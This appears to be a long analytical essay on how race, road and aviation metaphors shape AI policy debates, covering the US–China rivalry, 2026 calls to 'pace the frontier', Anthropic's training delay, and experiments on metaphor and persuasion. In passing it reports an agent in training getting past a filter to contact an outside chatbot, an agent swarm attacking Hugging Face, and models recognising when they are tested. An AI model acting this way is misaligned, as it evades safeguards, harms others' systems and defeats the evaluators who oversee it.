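An army doesn't need AGI to benefit from AI. *Artificial Intelligence & Future Warfare* argued in 2019 that AI had few strategic effects by itself but could make drones, guided missiles and cyber operations more effective. A country that is good at putting AI into factories may also be good at putting it into weapons, so the claim that China only wants adoption may not reassure an American general. The historian Niall Ferguson (2026), writing in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, describes two barely controlled races, one between companies and one between superpowers, and says that only money and physics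 constrain them.

Together, this is good evidence that the United States and China are in a serious economic and military competition, but weak evidence that China is rushing to build AGI. That competition is enough to justify keeping advanced chips away from a rival army, but it would take much more to justify accepting a higher risk of losing control of AI in order to build it first.

Even if the United States and China really are racing to build AGI, that might not be enough to justify trying to win. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) starts from the racers' own assumptions, that superintelligence would give a decisive military advantage and that states put survival first. It argues that the same assumptions that make winning attractive also make the race dangerous, because a state that saw its rival about to win would have a strong reason to attack first. The winner might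 also lose control of the superintelligence, or use it to undermine its own democracy.

The political scientist James Fearon doubts the first assumption. He argues in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, a collection by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), that AGI would not allow a reliable first strike against a well-prepared nuclear power, which could use decoys, move its weapons and keep its systems off networks. If he is right, a country could lose the race and still deter an attack. But Karl Mueller points out in the same collection that leaders act on what they believe. A government that wrongly thought it was about to lose its nuclear deterrent might still strike first.

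### How talk of a race could start one

Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018), in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, examined the risks of talking about a race as well as the risks of being in one. They wrote the paper in November 2017, a few months after China published its plan, and accepted that the talk reflected real changes, as companies competed for a small pool of researchers and governments announced ambitious goals. They worried that people who believe they are in a race have a reason to cut corners on safety and governance, and that the risk of conflict rises. They asked what AI researchers could do about this, and looked for ways to describe the rush to build powerful AI that would encourage collaboration and responsible progress.

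Later critics often call the race a self-fulfilling prophecy. Spelled out, the process would go like this:

1. American politicians and companies say that the country is in a race with China.
2. The US government acts accordingly. It spends more, relaxes safety rules and restricts China's access to chips.
3. Chinese officials can't tell whether these measures are defensive, so they prepare for the worst.
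4. China spends more, shares less and takes a greater interest in AGI.
5. Americans treat China's response as proof that they were right, and do more of the same.

The middle of this list describes what international relations scholars call a *security dilemma*, in which one state's defensive measures look like threats to another. Arbel and Tokson argue that the race metaphor itself creates such a dilemma.

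The process works only if each country's behaviour depends on what it expects from the other, as in a stag hunt. If they are in a prisoner's dilemma instead, the talk makes no difference.

The first two steps are well documented, but there is less evidence for the third. Samm Sacks, a China specialist at the think tank New America, was at a meeting in Shanghai when the American plan came out in 2025. According to Transformer, a Chinese participant remarked that the plan's first line made life very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety guardrails. This is only one remark, but unlike most of the other evidence, it concerns the plan's wording.

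For the fourth step, Rhodium Group's *The Real Stakes of the AI Race* describes a "snowball effect" between American technology controls and China's response. UTS (2025), in a second commentary, expected China to push harder for self-sufficiency after a dispute over Nvidia's chips. But China would presumably resent losing access to chips whatever metaphor accompanied the ban, and making chips at home is different from trying to build AGI first.

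If China announced an AGI programme next year, the timing alone wouldn't show whether it was responding to American speeches or whether its leaders had noticed how good the models had become. Better evidence would be Chinese documents or officials citing American race language as the reason for a new programme. It would also help to see Chinese policy shift after a burst of such language while the export rules stayed the same.

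The Trump administration has talked loudly about the race while letting more chips reach China, which is close to a test of whether American rhetoric or export controls do more to push China towards AGI. China should still be moving towards AGI if the rhetoric matters more, but the pressure on it should have eased if the controls do. The result will be hard to interpret because so many other things have changed at the same time.

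Talk of a race has not made cooperation impossible. Axios reported in September 2026 that the United States and China had agreed to hold a "super intelligence" dialogue after a summit between Trump and Xi Jinping. The Express Tribune reported that China's statement called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue".

The prophecy of a race can also fulfill itself inside one country, without any response from China. Foreign Affairs (2019) warned that the perception of a race would make everyone rush to deploy unsafe systems, and considered this the real danger, rather than falling behind. There is better evidence for this version. When Secretary of Defense Pete Hegseth ordered the military to adopt AI more widely, he said that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", where alignment means getting an AI system to pursue the aims people intend.

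The arms race with the Soviet Union didn't always lower safety standards. Khlaaf and Myers West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, give the example of Chauncey Starr, an engineer who helped develop the atomic bomb and later worked on nuclear power during that race. Starr proposed that nuclear power should cause at most about 100 deaths a year per million people, and that designers should aim far lower. He also thought engineers should estimate the risks and leave the public and its representatives to decide which were acceptable. Khlaaf and Myers West fear that AI companies are now making that decision themselves, using China as an excuse. They add that unreliable military AI would give an adversary more weaknesses to exploit, so lower standards could lose the advantage they were meant to protect.

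### The ethnic content of the rhetoric

An essay published by the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the technology industry, connects the language of the race with the "Yellow Peril", a Western tradition of treating Asian people and countries as threats by nature. The essay accuses the 2021 commission of reinforcing the idea that a conflict of civilisations between the United States and China is "both inevitable and just", though it accepts that concern about Chinese state surveillance is urgent. The institute's *China in Global Tech Discourse* gives the example of calls for "clean networks", a term for networks without Chinese technology that implies Chinese products are dirty.

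The race metaphor has no ethnic content of its own, since Americans used it about the Soviet Union for decades. The criticism therefore applies to what particular speakers add. One test is whether anything China did could change the speaker's mind. Someone who objects to facial recognition in Chinese policing would object less if the policing changed. Someone who believes China is a threat by nature would see no agreement with it as worth signing, and winning the race as the only remedy.

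Close reading can reveal such assumptions but can't measure how much they influence people. There are signs that these assumptions make contact between researchers harder. In May 2026, *China becomes a scapegoat for US data center backlash* (Capelouto, 2026) reported that allies of the technology industry had criticised Senator Bernie Sanders for holding a panel on AI's dangers with two Chinese scholars. Their objection to the scholars' links to the Chinese government was political and not necessarily ethnic, but it would rule out most Chinese experts who could help to negotiate safety rules.

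### The space race, air safety and electricity

In June 2026, Cambridge University published a collection of essays by people who want to replace the arms-race metaphor. The Bennett School of Public Policy's *Reimagining the AI Arms Race* (2026) introduces the collection. Verity Harding, who directs the project and used to run policy at DeepMind, accepts that countries will compete over AI. Computer Weekly's *Martha Lane Fox and other experts see AI arms race as damaging* reports that she would compare this competition to the Space Race, where she says diplomacy turned a dangerous rivalry into a system of rules.

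Her view has some historical support. In 1967, two years before the Moon landing, the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Outer Space Treaty, which bans nuclear weapons in orbit. They therefore agreed on rules while they were still racing to the Moon.

But Harding also says that AI has no finish line, while the Space Race had an unusually clear one. The Trump administration uses the same comparison to argue for winning the AI race. *Against the new space race* objects that the comparison presents technology as a zero-sum game, pressures governments to regulate less, and favours prestigious technology over what society needs. Harding uses the comparison to recommend the treaty, but most people who hear "space race" will think of the Moon instead.

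The treaty would also be hard to copy because AI is harder to monitor than rocket launches, which everyone can see. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, writing in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, point out that civilian and military AI are often the same, so checking compliance would mean looking into a rival's military and economic secrets. They suggest that leading states and companies instead form a "cartel" to make military AI distinguishable from civilian AI, for instance by using different hardware for each. That might help with weapons, but civilian models can also be dangerous.

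Martha Lane Fox, a digital entrepreneur and member of the House of Lords, prefers to compare AI with aviation. Airlines and manufacturers compete hard, yet they test and review every new tool, and flying has become the safest way to travel. This comparison addresses the worry about safety better than a race does, because careful rules and new technology have developed together in aviation.

Aviation became safe over decades, however, partly because people investigated crashes. Each crash was terrible for the people involved, but everyone else could learn from it. AI developers can learn in this way from smaller incidents, such as the attack on Hugging Face, but nobody could learn from a catastrophe that left no survivors. The comparison also seems to ignore China, which is what worries the people who talk about a race.

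Another alternative, already used by Chinese planners, is to present AI as a broad economic technology whose benefits depend on how countries use it. *The AI Arms Race and economic security* (2026), from the Bennett School of Public Policy, takes the same view. Electricity was a technology of this kind. No country won a race for it, and a country that got it second could still become rich. This comparison fits the evidence about adoption, but it makes catastrophic risk hard even to describe, because electricity has no equivalent to an AI system copying itself or breaking into other people's computers.

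Of the three, aviation offers the most practical answer to the objection that China won't follow the rules. Countries can protect their own airspace without waiting for a worldwide agreement. The European Union, for example, bans airlines that fall short of its safety standards, wherever they come from. A government with a large market could similarly test both American and Chinese AI models before allowing them to be sold there. Its own companies would gain nothing at home by being less careful than their foreign rivals. The tests wouldn't cover models that a foreign company or army kept for its own use.

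## Cars, cliffs, fog and brakes

Slowing down loses a race, but on an ordinary road it is just part of driving. People who want AI development to go more slowly therefore often compare it to a vehicle on a dangerous road. They have different dangers in mind, which call for different things from the driver:

| What the driver faces | Implied remedy | What has to be true of AI |
|---|---|---|
| A cliff ahead | Stop | Carrying on ends in catastrophe, and stopping is possible |
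| Fog | Slow down until the road is visible | Extra time brings better knowledge |
| A bus that won't stop | Steer | Somebody can change its direction, though nobody can halt it |
| A sharp bend | Put up guardrails | The direction is right, and the barriers hold at the present speed |

Guardrails are the mildest of these remedies because the car can keep its speed. But engineers design roadside barriers to hold vehicles up to a certain weight and speed, and a heavier or faster vehicle may break through. A filter that stops today's AI models from helping with a cyberattack could fail on next year's models, so anyone who relies on guardrails still has a reason to care about how fast AI develops.

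### A mountain road in fog

Yoshua Bengio told a conference in Montreal in September 2024 that AI development was like driving on a winding mountain road in fog. "There might be a precipice behind that fog", he said, adding that scientists didn't have enough evidence to know (Lowey, 2024, *AI development is like speeding in a car*). Bengio (2025) developed the comparison in TIME the following May, and used it again when he launched LawZero, an AI safety research non-profit.

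In the later version, from Bengio's *Introducing LawZero*, a driver takes his family up a newly built road with no signs or guardrails. They may be the first people to use it, and there is a great prize at the top. They can see steep drops on both sides through gaps in the mist. If the driver takes a turn too quickly, the car could end up in a ditch or, at worst, go over a cliff.

This comparison is more careful than the *Titanic* one, because nobody knows how the journey ends. It allows for accidents that people survive, such as the incidents of 2026, and the prize explains why a sensible person would be on the road. Even if the driver thinks a crash is unlikely, he should slow down if he can't stop within the distance he can see. The *Titanic* couldn't stop within the distance its crew could see, and fog shortens that distance for the driver.

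Fog usually lifts if a driver waits, but ignorance about AI goes away only if somebody does the research. Developing AI slowly is therefore useful only to the extent that people use the extra time for that research.

Bengio's metaphor also leaves out other cars. He writes literally that competition between companies and countries pushes them to accelerate, but the metaphor doesn't show this pressure, because a parent driving up a foggy mountain with no other cars on the road would simply slow down.

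Bengio's own project is more like building a guardrail than braking. LawZero is trying to develop what he calls a Scientist AI, which would explain and predict things without pursuing goals of its own. When another AI system proposed an action, the Scientist AI would estimate the probability of harm, and the system would not go ahead if that probability was too high. Bengio told Fortune (2026) that by January 2026 his optimism had risen "by a big margin" because he thought his research pointed to a technical solution. The Scientist AI would have to recognise kinds of harm that nobody has seen before, and companies in a hurry would have to install it.

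### The bus

Amodei wrote in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025) that "we can't stop the bus, but we can steer it". He thought the forces driving the technology were too powerful to stop, but that people could still choose what order to build things in, what to use them for, and how to introduce them to society. He particularly wanted faster progress in interpretability, the study of what happens inside AI systems, so that researchers could detect deception or other faults before the systems became overwhelmingly powerful.

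Unlike a runaway bus, which keeps moving without its passengers' help, AI development continues because companies such as Amodei's pay for it. His claim makes more sense if it is about competitors, who will carry on if one company stops. That is plausible, but it is the race metaphor again, and the bus metaphor obscures the fact that people are deciding to continue.

Amodei did think the bus could slow down somewhat. If the United States and other democracies had a lead of one or two years over China, he wrote, they could "spend" part of it on interpretability before building the most powerful systems. He thought any slowdown would be essentially impossible if China drew level.

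The dates in his essay suggest that it would have needed to slow down a lot. Amodei bet that interpretability would become a reliable way of diagnosing even very advanced models in five to ten years, or between 2030 and 2035. He also thought that a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive as early as 2026 or 2027. The closest of these dates are three years apart, so using up a lead of one or two years wouldn't have closed the gap. He also set a nearer goal, for interpretability to reliably detect most problems in models by 2027, and argued that partial progress would help too.

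### An aeroplane with a stated risk

In their talk *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), the technology critics Tristan Harris and Aza Raskin compared AI to an aeroplane. They asked the audience to imagine that half the engineers who built it saw at least a 10 percent chance that everyone on board would die. Few people would get on. The implied remedy is to keep the plane on the ground until it is safe.

The number came from a 2022 survey by the research project AI Impacts, which contacted about 4,300 researchers who had published at two leading machine learning conferences and received 738 replies. The question behind the aeroplane comparison asked how likely it was that human inability to control advanced AI would cause extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power. Only 162 people answered it, and their median answer was 10 percent. "Half of AI researchers" therefore meant about 80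 people, as the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell pointed out in a 2023 fact-check.

Apart from the sample's size, one problem is that researchers who worried about AI may have been more likely to reply. Most of those who did reply had not built the leading systems, so they were more like people who work somewhere in aviation than the plane's own engineers. The wording probably mattered too. Another group answered a question about extinction or loss of power from AI advances of any kind, and their median was 5 percent. Their median should have been the higher one, since their question covered everything in the other question. The difference could be chance, or the other question's mention of losing control may have made a disaster easier to imagine.

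*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace et al., 2024) reports a much larger survey that AI Impacts ran in 2023, with 2,778 respondents. The medians were again 5 and 10 percent. Depending on the question, 38 to 51 percent of respondents gave at least a 10 percent chance to an outcome as bad as extinction. The original figure was therefore at the high end of what the larger sample supports, but not wildly wrong.

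Other methods gave lower estimates. In a 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute asked participants for the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. The median estimate was 3 percent among AI experts and 0.38 percent among superforecasters, who have unusually good records of predicting events.

The comparison still holds after these corrections, because hardly anyone would board a plane with a 0.38 percent chance of crashing either. Its main weakness is that engineers can base their estimates on millions of flights, while nobody has ever observed the outcome the AI researchers were estimating. The survey's main questions also had no deadline, so the 10 percent covers all of the future rather than a single trip. In another respect, the situation is worse than the one Harris and Raskin described, because a passenger can refuse to board a plane, but AI developers are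 exposing everyone to the risk, including people who never agreed to it.

### The dispute of 2026

On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed its part in the attack on Hugging Face, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". MLex's *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development* (2026) quotes the statement's request for an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". Nolan (2026) explained in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that the employees wanted to be able to slow down if it ever became necessary, which amounts to asking for brakes without saying when anyone should use them.

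In a response reproduced in thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, OpenAI said the world would need to pace AI "at some point in the future". Altman sounded a little more urgent in Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), which quotes him saying "we may have to pace the rate of AI development" so that society has time to protect itself.

On 12 September, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, argued that the time had come. AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, he wrote, mainly because AI systems were helping to build their successors, a process known as *recursive self-improvement*. He also feared that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of agents like the one that attacked Hugging Face could take over the entire internet. He proposed three steps:

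1. Each frontier developer gives outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have, so that they can check whether it keeps its promises.
2. Developers in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with help from their governments where the law gets in the way.
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, and take seriously the difficulty of checking them.

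Amodei explained why he hadn't wanted the pause that others called for in 2023. He argued that models could do so little then that studying their dangers would have been like learning human psychology from bacteria. By 2026 models had become "an almost endless gold mine of insight", and he thought an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. This is a reasonable point about laboratory research, but companies and governments could have used the time after 2023 to improve computer security, train evaluators and work out how to check an agreement. None of this needed a more dangerous model.

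Other executives were supportive. Altman promised to admit evaluators too, and Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right". Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* points out that neither endorsed the whole plan. Musk later said research was unlikely to slow but companies could withhold new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Withholding them would not have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, which happened during a test.

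The reaction from governments was hostile. *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, from the newsletter The Algorithmic Bridge, reports that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also supported Amodei, but that Trump refused to slow down because "whoever wins AI wins". Trump was afraid that a slowdown would help China, while the Chinese newspaper Global Times called the proposal an attempt to curb China's AI development and preserve American dominance. The newspaper's suspicion had some basis, since Amodei wanted to keep advanced chips from China while cooperating with it on safety.

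On 23 September, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar unveiled a bill that would permanently ban artificial superintelligence and pause the most advanced AI development until a new federal department had written safety rules. Some violations would carry prison sentences of up to 20 years. In a press release that the Orlando Advocate reprinted as *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, Sanders said that a driver racing towards a cliff doesn't just ease off the gas: "You hit the brakes." He also told reporters that he would rather be called an alarmist than a grandfather "who is asleep at the wheel", as Common Dreams reported in *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*. The day before the bill was unveiled, Trump had told the United Nations that his government would encourage superintelligence, "not rein it in".

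The Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) described the bill as unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress. Hours after Sanders and Casar announced it, the heads of two leading AI companies told the UN Security Council they were willing to slow down, according to Scripps News' *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (2026).

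On 30 November, Amodei revised his bus metaphor in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), writing that at "this most treacherous stretch of the journey" people needed to slow down as well as steer. He still considered stopping "both infeasible and undesirable". He asked for laws requiring risk assessments, independent tests and embedded evaluators, along with a speed limit on self-improving AI and safety thresholds that companies must meet before they advance. He also announced that Anthropic had delayed training its next frontier model. A few hours later, Altman and Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI, proposed flexible limits on how much smarter than people a superintelligence could become, as UA.News reported in *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026).

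Casar replied that "laws are better" than blog posts, and Sanders repeated his call for a ban in the Senate in December.

### Whether there is a cliff

Amodei and Sanders both want AI development to go more slowly than it does now, but they disagree about how much to slow it and about what lies ahead. Amodei thinks that people can make the risks "very small" with the right choices, so in his metaphor the dangerous stretch of road ends and the journey continues. In Sanders's metaphor, the road leads to a cliff, and a driver who stops there can't go on.

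The Sanders bill treats superintelligence as a cliff and bans it permanently. It treats developing other advanced AI like driving in fog, and pauses it only until there are rules and a way to check models. "No one is coming to take away your ChatGPT", Casar said. Sanders isn't certain about the cliff. In a December speech quoted in *Bernie Sanders Declares National Emergency Over AI, Demands Ban* (Giella, 2026), he accepted that the experts' fears might be misplaced and said he "would rather be safe than sorry".

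That reasoning supports caution, but it doesn't settle how much, because stopping could also do harm. Amodei, whose father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later, believes AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. If he is right, a great many people who could have been saved would die during a ten-year delay. But that isn't a reason to build superintelligence if it would kill everyone.

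Amodei says that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that he can find no explanation of why Amodei thinks safe development is possible, or expects to notice in time if it isn't. Common Dreams reports a related objection from Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project in *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026). They argue that nobody can reliably tell how dangerous a model might become, so inspecting models one at a time would let companies continue dangerously "with a stamp of approval".

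If they are right, slower driving helps less than it seems to, because the driver still can't see the edge when he gets there. The finding that models increasingly recognise when someone is testing them supports their view. But investigators did work out afterwards what the Hugging Face swarm had done and largely why, so the fog isn't total. The new arrangements at Anthropic and OpenAI might show how much evaluators with full access to a company can find out beforehand. Mowshowitz says the companies haven't yet given evaluators everything they promised, partly to protect trade secrets.

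### Whether anyone can brake

Developers stopped some of their work several times in 2026, which makes it possible to check the claim that nobody can.

Altman said the attack on Hugging Face had forced OpenAI to pause training. The company announced on 18 August that it had stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on models it meant to release. It held back its largest planned training run until 28 August, according to its own account in *Path to Astra*. In late September it stopped work on its most capable models again, after an agent in training got past a filter and contacted an outside chatbot. The Associated Press reported that training would resume only when OpenAI was confident in its additional safeguards. Anthropic wrote in August that it had suspended some of its riskier training for several weeks and halted outside cybersecurity tests.

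All of these followed accidents or near misses. Anthropic's delay in November is a better test, because Amodei said no incident had caused it. The company moved the start of pretraining, the long first stage in which a model acquires its basic abilities, from November to January. It may extend the delay if its security isn't good enough by then. It transferred dozens of engineers from improving capabilities to safety and related work, and more than 100 other employees were due to follow. Smaller experiments continued, and Amodei admits they will make up for some of the lost time.

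So a company can stop a large training run, keep its staff busy and start again later, but that doesn't mean it could stop for a year. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because American frontier developers are rarely more than a few months apart, according to *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a critical account of his essay reposted by Freedom Bunker. Six weeks would use up about half of a three-month lead. The same account puts the American lead over Chinese models at no more than 6 to 12 months in most cases, so six weeks would use up roughly an eighth to a quarter of that lead.

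Other companies showed little sign of braking at the same time. Freedom Bunker says Google had released four frontier models since the middle of October, the last of them on 18 November. OpenAI began to release GPT-6 Astra less than a week after it ended the hold on its largest run. A critic could therefore say that Anthropic only gave up part of its lead, without slowing the industry as a whole. A defender could answer that someone has to go first before others will follow. January is too early to judge, since competitors took months to copy Anthropic's safety framework in 2023.

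Investors seem to have been less of an obstacle than one might expect. Anthropic announced the delay 11 days after its shares began trading. Citing Reuters, Parekh (2026) reported in his newsletter *AI* that the shares rose about 8 percent in early trading after the announcement. One morning's price is weak evidence, especially since the announcement included other things, but the shares at least did not fall when the company braked.

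A company can also brake for part of a year and still make more progress than it did the year before. METR examined Anthropic's internal data from mid-August to late October, the period in which Amodei called for a slowdown. It estimated that the company was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*. METR's researchers disagreed about parts of the analysis, and Anthropic's redactions limited what they could publish. But if the estimate is right and Anthropic stopped completely for six weeks of the year, it would still make as much progress in the other 46 weeks as it would have made in about 92 weeks at the earlier pace.

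This helps explain why people doubt the companies' sincerity. Critics can reply that an executive who asks for a speed limit could drive more slowly without one. In MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* (2026), the senator's office complained that companies had promised to halt if their safeguards fell behind but had taken no meaningful steps. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, quoted by Common Dreams, agreed with much of Amodei's November essay but noted that the one federal bill Anthropic had supported would have restricted the government's power to block dangerous models. He wanted Congress to write the strong law that Amodei described and see whether Anthropic backed it.

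The pauses show that the reply is partly right. Companies can slow down for weeks on their own, though they used to talk as if they couldn't. The prisoner's dilemma makes longer slowdowns difficult, but a law that covered every American developer would remove much of that difficulty. Chinese developers would still be competing, but if their models are 6 to 12 months behind, American developers could all delay for some months before the Chinese caught up.

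### A speed limit for self-improvement

Anthropic's most specific proposal is a waiting period. The company now bars any new model that advances the frontier from working on its successors for 14 days, except on safety research. Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days. Freedom Bunker reports that he compares the waiting period to a control rod in a nuclear reactor. A control rod suits recursive self-improvement better than a brake does, because a car slows down when the driver takes his foot off the pedal, but a chain reaction can keep growing until something absorbs the neutrons that feed it.

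The earlier example of an intelligence explosion, in which design times start at one year and halve with each generation, gives an idea of what a wait could do. If each machine has to wait *w* years before it starts, *n* generations take

2(1 − ½ⁿ) + *nw* years

The first part never reaches two years, but the second part grows with every generation, so the number of generations in any period is limited:

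| Waiting period | Generations by the end of the third year |
|---|---|
| None | No limit |
| 14 days | 26 |
| 60 days | 6 |
| 90 days | 4 |

The wait Anthropic has adopted would still allow about two generations a month once design time became negligible. A wait of 90 days would allow four a year, which might give people time to study each model. These estimates of the effect are optimistic, because older models and human researchers could keep working on the next design during the wait. The wait also doesn't limit how much each generation improves on the last, so four very large steps a year could be more dangerous than 26 small ones.

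Andrew Yoon of the non-profit CivAI called the proposed waiting periods "too fast". He pointed out that nothing in Amodei's plan would stop progress from accelerating dramatically. A speed limit usually slows drivers down, but the one in this plan may be well above anyone's current speed.

### Many drivers and several roads

A car has one driver, who can brake without asking anybody, while AI development involves several companies, their investors, their chip suppliers, and at least two governments that could force the companies to stop. A driver who slows down on a mountain road also makes his passengers safer whatever the other cars do. Because a catastrophe caused by any AI company could harm everyone, one careful company protects people only if the others are careful too, whether by their own choice or because it persuaded them.

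Giving the government control of the brake would solve part of this problem, but some people don't trust the government with it. The entrepreneur Brivael Le Pogam, quoted by Freedom Bunker, objected that Amodei writes pages about making AI behave and nothing about the officials who would have the power to switch it off. He also expects rules for frontier developers to favour companies with many lawyers. Neither danger exists in a car, because the driver has no reason to use the brake against a rival.

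The single driver also makes it hard to distinguish two objections to a pause. Amodei calls a pause infeasible, which is mostly about other drivers, and undesirable, which is partly about the road. Mowshowitz would like him to say whether he would want an indefinite pause if every relevant country and company took part. If he would, then he and Sanders mainly disagree about what China and other developers would do, and better ways to verify an agreement might help them agree. If he wouldn't, they also disagree about whether a pause is desirable, which no treaty could settle.

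A car also moves at only one speed at a time, whereas people can speed up some kinds of AI and slow down others. Casar's bill would ban systems that build their own successors or help to design biological weapons, but he doesn't object to existing chatbots. Anthropic exempts safety research from its waiting period. Bengio wants to develop AI that makes predictions but doesn't act, which is more like taking a different road than driving slowly up his mountain. A biologist who wants faster drug discovery could support all three policies, so asking whether she is for the accelerator or the brake would be misleading.

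## Whether metaphors change opinions and policies

Bernie Sanders wants to hit the brakes, Amodei describes a treacherous stretch of road, and the Trump administration wants to win a race. They presumably expect these metaphors to persuade people. Psychologists have tested whether metaphors can persuade, mostly with subjects other than AI, and they disagree about the results.

### Crime as a beast or a virus

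The best-known experiments are about crime. Thibodeau and Boroditsky (2011), in *Metaphors We Think With*, first tested how people respond to two metaphors when they take them literally. They asked 28 people to imagine either a wild beast preying on a city or a virus infecting it, and to suggest what the city should do. Everyone who imagined the beast wanted to catch it and kill or cage it, while everyone who imagined the virus wanted to find its source and stop it from spreading.

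The researchers then gave 485 students a paragraph about rising crime in Addison, an invented city. All the students saw the same statistics, but half read that crime was "a wild beast preying on" Addison and half that it was "a virus infecting" it. The students wrote what they thought Addison should do. Two coders, who didn't know which version each student had read, sorted the answers into enforcement (such as more police and prisons) and reform (such as better schools and less poverty). In the beast group, 74 percent proposed enforcement, compared with 56 percent in the virus group.

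So about 18 students in every 100 would have answered differently if they had read the other version, assuming the metaphor changed nobody's answer in the opposite direction. Yet when asked which part of the paragraph had influenced them most, only 3 percent picked the metaphor, and most picked the crime figures.

Thibodeau and Boroditsky ran four more experiments online, with between about 170 and 250 people in each analysis:

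| What participants did | Enforcement, "beast" | Enforcement, "virus" |
|---|---|---|
| Read a paragraph with several metaphorical phrases (the students) | 74% | 56% |
| Read a paragraph with one metaphorical word, in the first sentence | 71% | 54% |
| Gave a synonym for "beast" or "virus", then read a paragraph without either word | 64% | 65% |
| Read the one-word version, then chose what to investigate from a list | 40% | 22% |
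| Did the same, but with the metaphor in the last sentence | 31% | 36% |

The synonym task had no effect, so just thinking about beasts doesn't seem to make people want more police. The metaphor also had no effect when it came last. Thibodeau and Boroditsky argue that an early metaphor changes how people understand what follows, such as a sentence about the city's weakened "defense systems", which could suggest either fences or an immune system. If they are right, a politician who wants people to think of a cliff should mention it at the start of the speech. But this rests on a comparison between two fairly small experiments.

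They also compared the metaphor's effect with that of political party. Across the online experiments, Republicans were 8 points more likely than other participants to favour enforcement, while the metaphor made a difference of about 18 to 22 points in the two online experiments where it had an effect. They concluded that a metaphor could matter more than party.

### A failed replication and a reply

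It was hard to tell from the 2011 experiments whether the beast metaphor had made people tougher, the virus metaphor had made them more lenient, or both. The closest thing to a neutral group was the people given the synonym task, who read a paragraph without either word. About 64 percent of them favoured enforcement, between the results for the two metaphors, and Thibodeau and Boroditsky took this as a sign that both metaphors had an effect. But they were in a separate experiment, and all of them had just been thinking about beasts or viruses. In *When Do Natural Language Metaphors Influence Reasoning?*, Steen, Reijnierse and Burgers (2014) tested the two metaphors alongside a version that just called crime "a problem". They also suspected that other figurative phrases in the paragraph were adding to the metaphor's effect, so they wrote a version without those phrases. Their participants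 ranked five measures: street patrols, longer prison sentences, neighbourhood watch programmes, education and jobs. Each person's score was the number of enforcement measures among their top two.

The first three experiments, one of them in Dutch, had about 250 participants each and found no effect of the metaphor. Steen and colleagues calculated that they would need at least 967 people to have a good chance of finding a small effect, so they ran a fourth experiment with 1,026. The average scores were nearly identical: 1.05 for the beast, 1.09 for the virus and 1.10 for the problem. The small difference between beast and virus was the opposite of the predicted effect.

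In two of the experiments, participants also ranked the measures before reading anything. In the American experiment, the average score rose from 0.75 to 1.15 after reading, with no reliable difference between the versions. Steen and colleagues suggest that reading about crime makes people favour enforcement whatever the metaphor. The comparison is a little unfair, because the first ranking was about the country's top ten cities and the second about Addison, where crime was rising fast. Still, the facts in a report may well matter more than its metaphors. A voter who reads about the attack on Hugging Face might want tighter rules whether or not the article mentions a cliff.

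Thibodeau and Boroditsky (2015), in *Measuring Effects of Metaphor in a Dynamic Opinion Landscape*, replied that the replication had failed because of neighbourhood watch. Steen and colleagues had counted it as enforcement, as the original researchers once did. On a scale from 0 (reform) to 100 (enforcement), 35 people had given it an average of 59 in the earlier research, but 242 people gave it only 37 in 2014. Thibodeau and Boroditsky ran the experiment again with 526 people and added the 350 from Steen and colleagues' largest experiment who had read the original paragraph with one of the two metaphors. They looked only at each person's first choice. Neighbourhood watch was the favourite of 32 percent of the virus group and 20 percent of the beast group, so the result depends on how one classifies it:

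| Neighbourhood watch counts as | Enforcement, "beast" | Enforcement, "virus" |
|---|---|---|
| Enforcement (the older ratings) | 54% | 61% |
| Reform (the 2014 ratings) | 34% | 30% |

Under the older classification, the metaphor appears to have the opposite of its predicted effect. The newer classification makes more sense because the ratings come from the same period as the answers. But Thibodeau and Boroditsky adopted it after Steen and colleagues had published their results, and an effect that reverses when one item is reclassified is not very secure.

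They ran another experiment that avoided the problem by offering only two measures, patrols and education. In the beast group, 61.0 percent chose patrols, compared with 53.4 percent in the virus group. They tested whether more than half of the 521 answers matched the metaphor, and the result just passed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.039). Comparing the two groups directly gives weaker evidence, because the difference of 7.6 points has a margin of error of about 8.5 points and so could be zero.

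In this experiment, 71 percent of Republicans and 49 percent of Democrats chose patrols. That 22-point gap is nearly three times the effect of the metaphor, so the earlier claim that a metaphor could matter more than party did not hold up.

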